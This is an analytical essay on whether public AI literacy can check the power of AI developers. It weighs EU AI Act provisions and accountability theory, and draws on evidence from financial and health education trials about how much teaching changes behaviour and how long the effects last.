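# Can public AI literacy check the power of AI developers?

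## The claim that an informed public can check AI developers

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. Several governments now promote it. Canada launched an initiative for the general public in September 2026, the United Kingdom offers workers a free module with official badges they can show employers, and Singapore has put AI into every level of schooling, as *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports.

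Much AI literacy teaching prepares people for work, but many governments, educators and campaigners also expect it to enable the public to hold the companies that build AI to account. This expectation appears in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which opens with recitals explaining the purpose of its rules. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Recital 20 lists "to enable democratic control" as one reason for AI literacy, along with getting the most benefit from AI and protecting rights, health and safety.

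### Skill with AI and knowledge of who decides

The Act's definition of AI literacy is narrower than that ambition. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator, quotes Article 3(56), which defines the term as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers providers (roughly, the companies that develop AI systems), deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work or services) and "affected persons". Recital 20 adds that affected persons should know how decisions made with AI's help will affect them. Neither passage mentions knowing who decided how a system works or how to get it changed, though the definition does refer to people's "respective rights and obligations" under the Act. The training duty in Article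 4, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened in July, covers only staff and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf.

The missing part is civic AI literacy, which means knowing who decides how AI is built and used and how people can challenge those decisions. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, say that a person with this literacy would know how the law regulates AI (or fails to), which institutional interests shape its development, what mechanisms of public accountability exist, and how individuals and communities can take part in them.

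A person can be skilled at using AI and know little about who makes decisions about it, or the reverse. An accountant who gets excellent work out of a chatbot may have no idea who approved its release, while a parent who has never typed a prompt may know which committee signs the school district's software contracts and when it next meets. Lund and Teel draw a similar line between "consumers", who use AI outputs competently within a frame they did not shape, and "agents", who understand the frame and can contest it. On their account, even a user with great technical skill is a consumer if they don't understand the frame or can't contest it.

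Scholars do not agree on whether "literacy" should include the knowledge needed to hold AI developers accountable. Islam, Morshed and Islam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development*, limit the word to basic recognition and use, and treat critical analysis and governance as more advanced competencies. Their survey of 300 people from a range of professions found fairly strong technical awareness and much weaker readiness on ethics and governance. So a country could raise its AI literacy score considerably without its public learning much of what it needs to hold developers accountable.

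### What developers decide

A developer is a company that builds AI models and decides when and how to release them. Its power begins with deciding what to build, including what a model will refuse to do and which values it will favour. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that developers of the most advanced models are in effect setting public rules, because the "constitutions" and guardrails they write shape what people across the world can say and find out. No electorate authorised them to set these rules. The company also decides the timing of a release, usually before any customer has seen the product.

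Developers also decide much of what outsiders can know. Abiri distinguishes opacity caused by complexity, where even experts struggle to explain why a model produced an answer, from opacity caused by ownership, where a company withholds data, prompts and model internals as trade secrets. A good course can help a little with complexity, but it cannot give people access to information that a company withholds.

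AI developers can also influence the rules. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, two British advocates of AI literacy, argue in their essay *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power* that where the public lacks facts, those with money and a feel for narrative can fill the gap and steer policy. Fewer and fewer organisations have the data, capital and expertise to train the most advanced models, as *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* also observes, so a small number of organisations hold all of these powers.

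Deployers have a different kind of power from developers, and usually less of it. A hospital or council can choose a system, switch it off or overrule it, but it generally cannot retrain the underlying model or see the developer's internal tests. Many public victories over AI are victories over deployers, and they may not show much about whether the public can check developers.

### What counts as a check

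The phrase "holding to account" is vague. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European governance, Mark Bovens defines accountability more strictly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor is obliged to inform the forum about its conduct and to justify it. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

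Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction is essential, because without it an organisation is merely providing information. The sanction can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum does not have to impose it itself. An audit office, for example, often has no power to punish anyone, but it can expose waste and leave parliament to apply pressure.

On this definition, two popular remedies, transparency and consultation, are not enough by themselves. Transparency supplies information, but there may be no body responsible for scrutinising it. Consultation gives people a say before a decision, but nobody has to answer to them afterwards. Bovens is also doubtful about what he calls social accountability, in which an organisation answers directly to citizens and interest groups, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*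 keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences, and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen on the need to build sanctioning capabilities as well as use them.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the model to AI using the example of Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the power of England's king. Clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress. This small forum had a clear procedure and a frightening sanction, the threat of armed force. Kun concluded that in 2025 neither market pressure nor legal requirements were strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

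A check on a developer is a practice through which people can find out what the developer does, judge it, and penalize the developer or make it change. This definition is slightly broader than Bovens's definition of accountability, because the developer need not owe anyone an explanation. Newspaper reporting based on leaked documents can be a check. So can customers leaving, if enough of them leave for a reason the company can identify.

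One of Bovens's own examples is more favourable to the public. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online, with benchmarks that let parents compare them. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents used the detailed reports to leave a school ("exit") or to complain or campaign to change it ("voice"). Head teachers nevertheless felt a growing obligation to account for themselves in public. If that is right, an audience can discipline an organisation just by being there. But the parents were relying on inspectors who could go into the schools, look around and publish what they found.

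### Three versions of the claim

People who say AI literacy will check developers have at least three mechanisms in mind, and each requires something different from the public.

In the market version, literate users protect themselves and their choices put pressure on companies. Someone who knows that chatbots invent facts will verify answers, keep private data out of the conversation and switch to a better product if there is one. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia connect literacy to this kind of agency for consumers, employees and users of public services. In the strongest form of the argument, this works without a campaign or a new law, because a company that sells the same product to everyone has to satisfy its careful customers, and the careless ones benefit too. Kun gives the example of networking equipment makers, who submit their products to compatibility tests because nobody will buy a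 WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. That example depends on buyers being able to notice the fault, which is hard with AI.

The political version relies on rules and public decisions. Data & Society, an independent research organisation in the United States, has developed its fullest practical form. The organisation's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (February 2026) introduced AI Civics, an initiative modelled on the school subject that teaches Americans how their government works. The programme's page, *AI Civics*, presents AI as a civic matter, where people have rights and duties and can act together, and not just as software they should learn to operate.

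The case for this claim starts with what people already do. Workers use collective bargaining to shape how employers bring in AI. Activists put pressure on the local authorities that grant permits for data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Students and parents push for changes in what schools buy. They all had to learn the relevant procedures first, so teaching those procedures should get more people to use them. People seem to want this knowledge. At public events that Data & Society ran with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025, people who used AI daily were uneasy about it and wanted to know where they could act, though people who attend a talk on AI are probably keener than most. The knowledge should also stay useful, because a school board's rules change much more slowly than chatbots do. Local decisions also have a date and a known decision-maker, so a few dozen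 people who turn up can make a difference.

In May Data & Society (2026) announced $2 million for the programme from Humanity AI, a philanthropic coalition. The programme will run for two years, starting with libraries and then seeking out labour organisations, faith groups and educational communities. Its stated aims include democratic power over the institutions that create AI, but most of the levers it names act on deployers, such as employers and school districts. Data centre permits affect developers more directly, since a refusal can delay the computing capacity they need. But a council that refuses a permit still learns nothing about a model's safety tests and gets no say in its release.

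Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia argue that a more literate public would raise its own questions about AI instead of choosing among those on offer. In 2023 a UK government body asked people to pick the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. Job losses came first with 45%, followed by a loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Environmental damage was not on the list, so the survey could not record it as a public concern. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also credit activism fed by AI literacy with successful challenges, citing the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which dropped a discriminatory algorithm, and the government's U-turn on grading A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, by algorithm during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both were decisions by public bodies about their own use of an algorithm, and the essay offers no evidence that literacy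 teaching had reached the people who fought them. On the general link from AI literacy to civic participation, they write only "We might suppose" and extrapolate from media literacy, where one study found that teaching raised adolescents' intention to take part in civic life.

Lund and Teel present the broadest form of the political version. They count sending feedback, answering public consultations, labour organising and campaigning for regulation as participation, and say none of it requires technical sophistication. Their main example of a formal route is the consultation on the EU's AI Act, which drew over 400 responses from civil society organisations, academic institutions and affected communities. They concede that such routes remain marginal compared with the scale of AI's use. Many of the respondents were also organisations and universities, which would presumably have replied whatever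 the general public knew.

In the legitimacy version, experts oversee AI developers and literacy lets everyone else follow that oversight. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. Accuracy does not produce that belief if people cannot follow the reasons. Abiri therefore wants familiar public institutions to make the rules in locally credible language, and people to have a way to get decisions reviewed. Islam and colleagues propose a matching division of labour, in which citizens need to know what AI is and does, professionals need to know how to run and evaluate it, and policymakers need to know why it behaves as it does and what could go wrong.

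This is the least demanding version of the claim, and perhaps the most plausible for that reason. It puts much of the burden of explanation on institutions. It would also give an expert body some public support when a developer disputes a damaging finding, because people who understand the finding are harder to dissuade. Its weakness is that people can believe oversight is legitimate even when it isn't good. Abiri describes how platforms copy the look of courts, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, and argues that this can justify how a company moderates speech but not its having that power at all. Literacy would have to help people distinguish good oversight from oversight that only looks legitimate.

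### From a lesson to a constraint

For teaching to constrain a developer, several things have to happen in turn:

- Reach: the teaching gets to enough people, including those who would not have sought it out.
- Learning: they come away knowing something they did not know before.
- Retention: they still know it when an occasion to use it arrives.
- Action: they do something differently, which is a higher bar than intending to.
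- Aggregation: enough of them act on the same target, at about the same time, for it to register.
- Response: the company changes course, or a state body makes it do so.

A weak link limits everything after it. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia mention a free University of Helsinki course that aimed in 2019 to teach 1% of EU citizens the basics of AI. Suppose a country of 50 million adults meets that target, so 500,000 people take a course. If, to use invented figures, half of them learn something new, half of those still know it a year later, and one in twenty of that group acts on it, then 6,250 people act. Doubling the quality of the lessons could at most double that number, and the number makes no difference if the company has no reason to respond.

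Whether 6,250 people is a lot depends on whether they act through politics or the market. It is about fifteen times the number of responses that Lund and Teel report for the EU consultation, but for a product with tens of millions of users, losing that many customers would be hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly churn. The market route therefore needs far more people to get through the early steps, while the political route depends more on aggregation and response.

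The chain also has shortcuts. Some people act without taking a course, a single reporter or lawyer can achieve as much as thousands of others, and a company may behave better because it expects scrutiny, as Bovens's head teachers did. These shortcuts make a check more likely but less attributable to mass literacy.

AI literacy programmes are too recent to have tested most of these steps, and Islam and colleagues point out that the field still has no standard way of measuring AI literacy. Researchers have run many more trials of financial, health and privacy education, which are older fields. Some of those trials followed up long after the lessons ended, though how much the programmes change behaviour remains in dispute. The comparison is reasonable because these programmes also teach ordinary people to deal with complicated systems run by better-informed organisations, but it probably makes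 the political version of the claim look stronger than it is. Someone who spends an evening challenging a developer gives up all of that time but shares any benefit with everyone else, unlike someone who learns to budget and keeps the money saved.

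## Financial education: how much behaviour changes and for how long

Financial education programmes teach people to budget, save, borrow and plan for retirement, using anything from a leaflet to a year of lessons. Dozens of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the teaching, provide unusually good evidence on whether it changes what people do. A widely repeated view is that the effects are small and fade quickly after the lessons.

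### The 2014 finding

That view goes back mainly to *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014), a meta-analysis that pooled 201 studies from 168 papers. It found that programmes to improve financial literacy explained only 0.1% of the variance in financial behaviour, that is, about a thousandth of the variation between people in behaviour such as saving and borrowing. The effect was weaker in low-income samples. It was negligible 20 months or more after the teaching, even for programmes with many hours of instruction.

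People's existing financial knowledge predicted their behaviour much better than financial education did. An earlier draft of the paper, *The Effect of Financial Literacy and Financial Education on Downstream Financial Behaviors* (2013), gives the breakdown for a slightly smaller set of studies. The correlation with behaviour was 0.134 across 101 studies that only measured financial knowledge, and 0.033 across 87 studies of teaching. In the 11 randomised trials among those 87, it was 0.009, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

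### Why knowledge predicts behaviour better than teaching does

Much of this gap probably comes from traits that knowledgeable people tend to share. People who can explain compound interest are also more likely to be good with numbers and to plan ahead, and either trait could lead them to save more, whatever they know about interest. When Fernandes and colleagues took such traits into account in three new studies, the link between knowledge and behaviour shrank dramatically. Collins, in *Education*, lists the traits as propensity to plan, willingness to take financial risks, and numeracy.

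Financial behaviour can also affect knowledge. Kaiser and Lusardi (2024), in *Financial Literacy and Financial Education*, point out that owning shares may teach people about the stock market. Some researchers try to avoid both problems with an "instrumental variable", which means using only the differences in knowledge that come from an outside event, such as a state's decision to require a school course. In Fernandes and colleagues' 2013 data, the studies that did this found a correlation of 0.071, about half the 0.153 in studies that did not, but still well above the figure for randomised trials.

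Fernandes and colleagues gave two further reasons, both about the teaching itself. Programmes raised people's knowledge surprisingly little, so people had little new knowledge to act on, and the programmes' effect on behaviour faded.

The same problem would affect evidence about AI. If a survey found that people who understand AI complain to companies more often, that would be weak evidence that a course would increase complaints, because people who learn about AI on their own may already be more inclined to complain.

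### The reply: 76 randomised trials

*Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, working paper 2020, final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* 2022) challenged the 2014 result using only randomised trials. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues found 76 of these by 2019, with more than 160,000 participants, while the 2014 meta-analysis had 13. The median programme involved seven hours of teaching, and the median measurement came about six months afterwards.

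On average, financial education raised knowledge by 0.20 standard deviations (SD) and improved financial behaviour by 0.10 SD. These figures are the difference between the taught and untaught groups, divided by the typical spread of the outcome. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.20 SD is 3 points.

The behaviours measured were saving, budgeting, borrowing, insurance and sending money abroad. None of these outcomes shows whether a bank changed its charges or products in response. So the trials can provide evidence on whether people learn, remember and act on the lessons, but not on whether many small changes in behaviour ever add up to pressure on a company.

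In an appendix to the working paper, Kaiser and colleagues also checked how Fernandes and colleagues had coded the early trials in 2014, and documented four factual errors. Fernandes and colleagues had recorded one Indian trial as reducing savings, when it had measured purchases of rainfall insurance and found a noisy increase. They accepted that correction. They had also classed three randomised trials as non-randomised. These errors are embarrassing, but they don't explain most of the disagreement. Kaiser and colleagues themselves attribute their more positive result mainly to the trials that appeared after 2014.

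Part of the disagreement is about units. For two groups of equal size, a correlation $r$ converts to an effect size $d$ in SD as follows:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The 2013 draft's correlation of 0.033, or 0.1% of the variance, is therefore equivalent to an effect of about 0.066 SD. Kaiser and colleagues' estimate of 0.10 SD explains only about 0.25% of the variance. They argue that "variance explained" makes useful effects look trivial, citing schooling programmes in developing countries. The median programme raises learning by about 0.13 SD, which explains less than half a percent of the variance in learning, yet one estimate equates it to 0.6 to 0.9 years of ordinary schooling.

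The claim that the new estimate is "more than five times as large" as the old one compares 0.10 SD with 0.018 SD, the 2014 figure for randomised trials alone. If the old estimate includes all the teaching studies in the earlier data, the increase is only from about 0.066 to 0.10. Comparing trials with trials is still fairer, since weaker study designs tend to overstate effects, but a reader who knows only the two headlines would think the two sides disagree more than they do.

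### Why the estimate moves from 0.065 to 0.10

When Kaiser and colleagues pooled their larger set of trials under the 2014 team's statistical assumption, they estimated an effect on behaviour of 0.065 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.043 to 0.089. The rise to 0.10 came from changing that assumption.

The 2014 team had used a common-effect model, which treats every trial as an attempt to measure one true effect, $\beta_0$. The result $y_j$ of trial $j$ differs from that effect only through sampling error:

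$$y_j = \beta_0 + \epsilon_j$$

Each trial gets a weight of $1/\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is its standard error, so large and precise trials dominate. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ from one programme to another, by an amount $\upsilon_j$ with variance $\tau^2$:

$$y_j = \beta_0 + \upsilon_j + \epsilon_j$$

The weights become $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma_j^2)$. Adding the same $\tau^2$ to every trial's variance brings the weights of large and small trials closer together, and $\beta_0$ is now the average of many true effects.

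The choice of model can change the average considerably. Suppose a large trial finds an effect of 0.03 SD with a standard error of 0.02, and a small one finds 0.20 SD with a standard error of 0.10. The common-effect model gives the large trial 96% of the weight, and the average is about 0.04. If $\tau$ is 0.10, the random-effects model gives the large trial only 66% of the weight, and the average rises to about 0.09. The real estimate also rose because smaller trials of financial education tend to report larger effects.

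The random-effects model is more realistic because a leaflet about pensions and a year-long school course are unlikely to have the same true effect. Kaiser and colleagues calculate that at least 86% of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance. But the model gives small trials more weight, and their results may look favourable partly because researchers and journals leave disappointing results unpublished.

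Correcting for publication bias lowers the estimated effect on behaviour. In Kaiser and colleagues' appendix, one standard correction gives 0.043 SD. A random-effects estimate from only the trials large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD gives 0.068 SD, and the seven trials able to detect 0.1 SD give about 0.04 SD. David McKenzie, a World Bank economist who has run several financial education trials, discussed the accepted version of the paper in Development Impact's *Do financial literacy interventions actually work better than I think they do?* That version added a newer correction, which gave 0.057 SD for behaviour and 0.15 SD for knowledge. Kaiser and Lusardi now summarise the effect on behaviour as 0.06 to 0.10 SD, so 0.10 SD is best read as the top of the plausible range.

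Effects also vary widely between programmes. Kaiser and Lusardi put the spread of true effects at about 1.2 times the average standard error, or roughly 0.10 SD. If the effects follow a bell curve around an average of 0.10 SD, about one programme in six does nothing or makes things worse. Their reanalysis of classroom programmes found an average effect of about 0.13 SD on saving but only about 0.02 SD on borrowing. *Is financial knowledge enough?* (Lorenz, Mauser and Zieser, 2025), a review of 68 studies for Austria's central bank, found consistent gains in knowledge but mixed results for behaviour. Several widely used school programmes in the review improved pupils' knowledge without significantly changing their behaviour.

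### How fast the effects fade

The evidence for rapid decay was based on less data than the 2014 headline suggests. In their 2013 draft, Fernandes and colleagues found only 29 papers that reported the delay between teaching and measuring behaviour, which averaged 11 months. They fitted a curve to these papers using hours of teaching, months of delay and the interaction between them. On that curve, one hour of teaching just before a decision had the same effect as 12 hours ten months earlier, and by 20 months even 24 hours of teaching had no significant effect.

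Kaiser and colleagues had many more estimates to work with. Their 2020 working paper groups the trials by the time between teaching and measurement:

| Time since teaching | Trials | Average effect on behaviour (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 34 | 0.099 |
| 6 months or more | 28 | 0.071 |
| 1 year or more | 18 | 0.088 |
| 18 months or more | 10 | 0.065 |
| 2 years or more | 7 | 0.057 |

The two-year effect is a little over half the size of the earliest one, and its confidence interval excludes zero. But each row of the table covers a different mix of programmes rather than the same people over time, and the later rows are subsets of the second, so the average can rise at one year and then fall again. Only the first drop, from 0.099 to 0.071, approaches statistical significance. The effect on knowledge also seems to fade, from 0.23 SD in the first six months to 0.14 SD later, and no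 trial tested it beyond 18 months.

Kaiser and colleagues write that the data cannot rule out either large lasting effects or long-run effects close to zero, because so few trials followed people for long enough. They also refitted the 2014 team's curve to 419 estimates from 52 trials and found no significant relationship between effect size and delay. This fails to confirm rapid decay, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that effects last. Lorenz and colleagues report that the published article also finds no rapid decay but includes few trials beyond 18 months.

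A later reanalysis by Kaiser and Lusardi does find a slow fade-out. Looking only at classroom programmes and assuming a straight-line decline, they estimated that the effect shrinks by about 0.0006 SD a week. At that rate, a course lasting less than an hour would lose its average effect on saving after about four years. The straight line is a strong assumption, since people may forget a lot at first and little afterwards.

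Two large school trials give more direct evidence. *The Long-Term Impact of High School Financial Education* (Bruhn, Garber and colleagues, 2024) used administrative records to follow 16,000 students for nine years after a trial in 892 Brazilian high schools. Students from the schools that taught the programme were less likely to borrow from expensive sources or repay late. In the short term, the programme had apparently led students to use more expensive credit, so an early follow-up alone would have been misleading. Kaiser and Lusardi report that a similar programme in Peru, costing about $5 a student, had no effect three years later on whether people took out loans, but cut late payments among borrowers by about 20%.

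People may keep up a new behaviour even after forgetting what they were taught. Kaiser and Lusardi cite a study by Horn and colleagues in which young people maintained new financial habits whether or not they retained what the course had taught them. This is encouraging for budgeting, which can become routine, but less so for civic AI literacy. Someone who wants to challenge a decision about AI once in five years has no routine to rely on and needs to remember, or look up, how to do it.

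### Compulsory courses and teaching at the right moment

Most adults offered financial education don't attend, which limits what even an effective course can achieve. McKenzie's Development Impact post describes a programme in Mexico City that sent out 40,000 invitations and received 42 responses. The organisers then recruited another way but still struggled to get people to come, even when they paid them $72. In another Mexican trial, with 100,000 credit card customers, 0.8% of those offered training attended.

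School requirements avoid this problem. Many US states require high-school students to study personal finance, and economists have compared students who graduated just before and just after a requirement began, and also compared them with students in states without one. Kaiser and colleagues list such studies that found higher credit scores, fewer defaults and less use of payday loans. These programmes operate at full scale, so the findings are more relevant to national policy than those of a small trial with enthusiastic teachers, but they depend on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time.

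Not all the mandate studies are positive. One study of requirements from 1957 to 1982 found no effect on investment or credit management, possibly because many of the courses were a single lecture by someone from a bank. Harvey and Urban, whom Kaiser and Lusardi cite, found that the requirements had no effect on retirement planning. Kaiser and Lusardi suggest that mandates work better for things students will soon have to deal with. *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior* (Kaiser and Menkhoff, 2017) pooled 126 studies and tentatively found that compulsory teaching had smaller effects than voluntary teaching. A mandate may therefore reach more people but have a smaller average effect.

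Timing also seems to matter. Kaiser and Menkhoff found larger effects when programmes taught people at a "teachable moment", just as they faced a relevant decision. Fernandes and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from their decay curve. They recommended "just-in-time" education tied to a specific behaviour, alongside regulation and changes to how choices are presented, such as better defaults (what happens when a person makes no choice). Among the programmes McKenzie describes from personal experience, the only clear success trained Indonesian migrants together with a family member shortly before the migrants left for much better-paid work abroad. It had large effects on knowledge, behaviour and savings.

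People usually know in advance that they will take out a mortgage or start a new job. Some decisions about AI also have a public date, such as a school board's vote on a software contract, and a library or union could run a session the week before. Developers rarely give the public that kind of notice before deciding to release a model, so just-in-time teaching probably suits campaigns aimed at deployers better than those aimed at developers.

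### Lauren Willis's case against financial literacy education

Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, has made the more basic objection that nobody should yet claim financial education is effective. In *Evidence and Ideology in Assessing the Effectiveness of Financial Literacy Education* (2009), she treated it as a form of financial regulation and examined whether the research justified it. She thought that "the barriers to research that would soundly demonstrate effectiveness may be insurmountable." Among other things, she questioned the reliability of people's reports of their own behaviour, since a course may teach them what they ought to say.

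In a statement to an expert panel, which All Pro Dad's *Abandoning Financial Education?* reproduces, Willis accepts that programmes can improve people's lives but thinks they are unlikely to do so by giving consumers essential financial knowledge. She argues that promoting education as the route to financial well-being sets up low- and moderate-income households to fail.

Her strongest claim, that research could not show any effect, no longer holds after these trials. Her worry about self-reports is still reasonable, because Kaiser and colleagues concede that few trials link to administrative records, though the Brazilian follow-up did and still found effects. The 2014 meta-analysis found weaker effects for poorer people. The 76 trials also show a smaller average effect for them, but the difference is not statistically significant.

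Her doubt about how programmes work has held up better. It fits Horn and colleagues' finding that habits can outlast knowledge, and Lorenz and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet identified the "active ingredients" of financial education. The Financial Access Initiative, a research group that is also sceptical, wrote in *Goodbye to Financial Literacy Month* that the 76 trials had not changed its view. It stressed that its doubts were about behaviour, since programmes clearly can teach people about finance. The claim that an informed public can check AI developers depends on people acting because of what they know. If a savings course works by prompting people to open an account, its success is poor evidence that a lesson on AI governance would lead anyone to challenge a company.

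### From standard deviations to people

An effect of 0.10 SD is small by a common rule of thumb in social science (anything below 0.20 SD), but medium on a newer scale for education programmes that Kaiser and colleagues prefer (0.05 to 0.20 SD). Counting the people who change their behaviour is more informative than either label.

Suppose that 30% of adults already keep a written budget, and that the tendency to budget follows a bell curve, with everyone above a certain cut-off keeping one. These assumptions, and the figures for reach below, are illustrative. A course that moves everyone who gets it up the curve by 0.10 SD raises the share who budget from 30% to about 33.6%. With the bias-adjusted effect of 0.057 SD, the share rises to about 32%.

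McKenzie instead converts effects by multiplying them by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome. For a behaviour that 20% of people already follow, 0.057 SD is then a gain of about 2.2 percentage points. In the 30% example, 0.10 SD becomes a gain of about 4.6 points rather than 3.6, so the two methods give broadly similar results.

If the course reaches a fifth of adults and raises the share of them who budget by 3.6 points, the share across all adults rises by about 0.7 points. In a country of 50 million adults, that is about 360,000 more people keeping a budget. The median programme in the trials that reported costs spent about $23 per participant. At that rate, teaching a fifth of adults would cost about $230 million, or $640 for each additional person who budgets. Reaching a fifth of adults is also an optimistic assumption. The University of Helsinki's AI course aimed to reach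 1% of people across the EU, and a budgeting course that reached 1% of adults in this country would produce about 18,000 more budgeters.

Far fewer people challenge an AI developer than keep a budget, and an effect of the same size changes fewer people's behaviour when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of adults would otherwise complain to a regulator about an AI company in a given year, an effect of 0.10 SD would raise that to about 1.3% among those who take the course. If a fifth of adults took it, that would mean roughly 30,000 more complaints a year, which a regulator would notice. But this assumes that teaching changes civic action as much as it changes how people manage their own money, and none of the financial trials tested that.

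Researchers now more or less agree that financial education has real but small effects, but they still dispute whether those effects fade quickly. The 2014 finding of rapid decay came from a curve fitted to 29 observations. Later trials suggest that somewhat more than half of the early effect survives at two years, and the Brazilian students were still borrowing more carefully long after that curve had reached zero.

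## Health and privacy literacy programmes

In some ways, health and privacy programmes are closer to AI literacy than financial education is. Health literacy programmes teach people to find, understand and use health information, and sometimes cover political action on the causes of ill health. Privacy programmes cover companies that, like AI companies, collect data from their own users.

### What the health reviews counted

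*Establishing the efficacy of interventions to improve health literacy and health behaviours* (Walters, Leslie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 controlled studies with 10,997 adults in nine countries. Teaching improved at least some aspect of health literacy in 15 of the studies. Only eight studies measured behaviour, such as diet, exercise, smoking or cancer screening, and seven of them found an effect.

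This looks much better than the record of financial education, but the studies were weak. Walters and colleagues judged 18 of the 22 to be at high risk of bias, meaning that design flaws could have distorted the results, and none to be at low risk. The last measurement came between zero and six months after each programme ended.

One of the most impressive results came from a trial with 560 Korean American women. Community health workers taught a single session of up to two hours, then phoned the women every month for six months and helped them navigate the health system. At the end, the odds that a woman had had a mammogram were about 18 times higher in the group that received this help. The researchers used medical records rather than the women's own reports. However, the phone calls and practical help may have contributed more to the result than anything the women learned. None of the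 22 studies tested whether better health literacy caused the change in behaviour, and in one study that improved both, the two were not correlated.

The programmes most similar to civic AI literacy did worse than the rest. They taught "critical health literacy", which combines advanced reasoning about health information with social and political action on what makes people ill. Of the four programmes, out of 22, that clearly taught it, three showed no significant improvement in health literacy and the fourth had mixed results. None measured behaviour, and two used tests that didn't cover everything they had taught. Four studies are too few to settle the question, but this is the kind of teaching that the political version of the AI claim most needs to work.

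*Applying the Electronic Health Literacy Lens* (Cheng, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on how long effects last. It reviewed 51 studies of health apps, websites and text messages for older, poorer, rural, less literate and ethnic minority groups. Most of these programmes tried to improve health directly, for example by helping people manage diabetes, so they are only a rough guide to literacy teaching. Thirteen studies measured people again between one week and 12 months after the programme. The effects had lasted in eight of them and had not in three, and the other two did not report whether the results were statistically significant.

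### Why these counts are too favourable

A count of successful studies does not show how large the effects were. It also gives a study of 59 people the same weight as one of 6,413, and Walters and colleagues' review includes both.

Seven successes in eight is also a suspiciously high rate for studies of this size. The eight behaviour studies had 1,268 participants in total, or roughly 80 per group on average. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, as in the financial trials, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in ten. The true effect would normally have to be around 0.5 SD for seven in eight to succeed. Either health teaching changes behaviour about five times as much as financial teaching does, or something else raised the success rate. *The Effect of Health Literacy Interventions on Self-management in Chronic Diseases*, a newer review, reports an even higher rate, with 13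 successes in 14 studies.

Some studies measured many behaviours, which gave them several chances of a positive result. Selective publication could also explain much of the apparent success. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a modestly useful programme and 30 find a significant effect. If journals publish all 30 of those but only one in ten of the other 70, the success rate among published trials is 81% (30 of 37) instead of 30%, even though nobody falsified a result.

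Publication bias has probably exaggerated the benefits of a related type of programme, which tells people how healthily others behave. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies and found a small, statistically significant benefit. After a correction for publication bias, the benefit disappeared, and the data moderately favoured no effect. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises the possibility that publication bias has also exaggerated the benefits of literacy teaching. It also describes a review of community health literacy programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles.

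Short follow-ups can also record a success before it fades. *Effects of WAKE.TAIWAN Healthy Lifestyle Web-Based Promotion Programs* cites earlier studies in which effects on diet and exercise peaked at six to eight weeks and were declining 20 to 36 weeks after the programme ended. *Maintaining or Losing Intervention-Induced Health-Related Behavior Change. A Mixed Methods Field Study* cites a review in which people who had lost weight were back at their original weight after about four years on average, so a six-month follow-up would have missed most of the regain. The eight lasting effects in Cheng and colleagues' review come from the quarter of studies that followed people up, and researchers probably have more reason to do so when a programme seemed to work at first.

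### Estimates of the size of health effects

Meta-analyses find smaller and less certain effects. *Enhancing patient knowledge and behaviour through digital health communication* (Alshanqiti, Alghabban and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed 30 studies of apps, websites, social media and other digital tools for patients, and could pool 12 of them. The tools raised knowledge or literacy by 0.25 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.54, so the true effect could be zero.

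Alshanqiti and colleagues' estimate for behaviour is much larger but comes from only two studies. The odds of the healthy behaviour were 3.57 times higher with the digital tool (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 7.97). If 20% of patients would have adopted the behaviour without the tool, that would raise the share to 47%, with a confidence interval of 29% to 67%. They left out unpublished work, which makes selective publication harder to rule out.

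The estimate for exercise is more precise. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* found that messages tailored to the individual raised physical activity by about 0.14 SD compared with no messages, and by about 0.23 SD compared with general ones. Tailored messages should have a larger advantage over no messages than over general ones, which suggests that the second figure, whose interval runs from almost zero to 0.45 SD, is mostly noise.

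Averages can also mislead when a few studies report very large effects. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of community-based interventions*, which covers health literacy programmes for parents and carers, reports a mean effect of 0.53 SD in randomised trials but a median of 0.32 SD. The mean in its non-randomised studies was 1.03 SD, about twice as large, as one would expect if weaker designs exaggerate effects.

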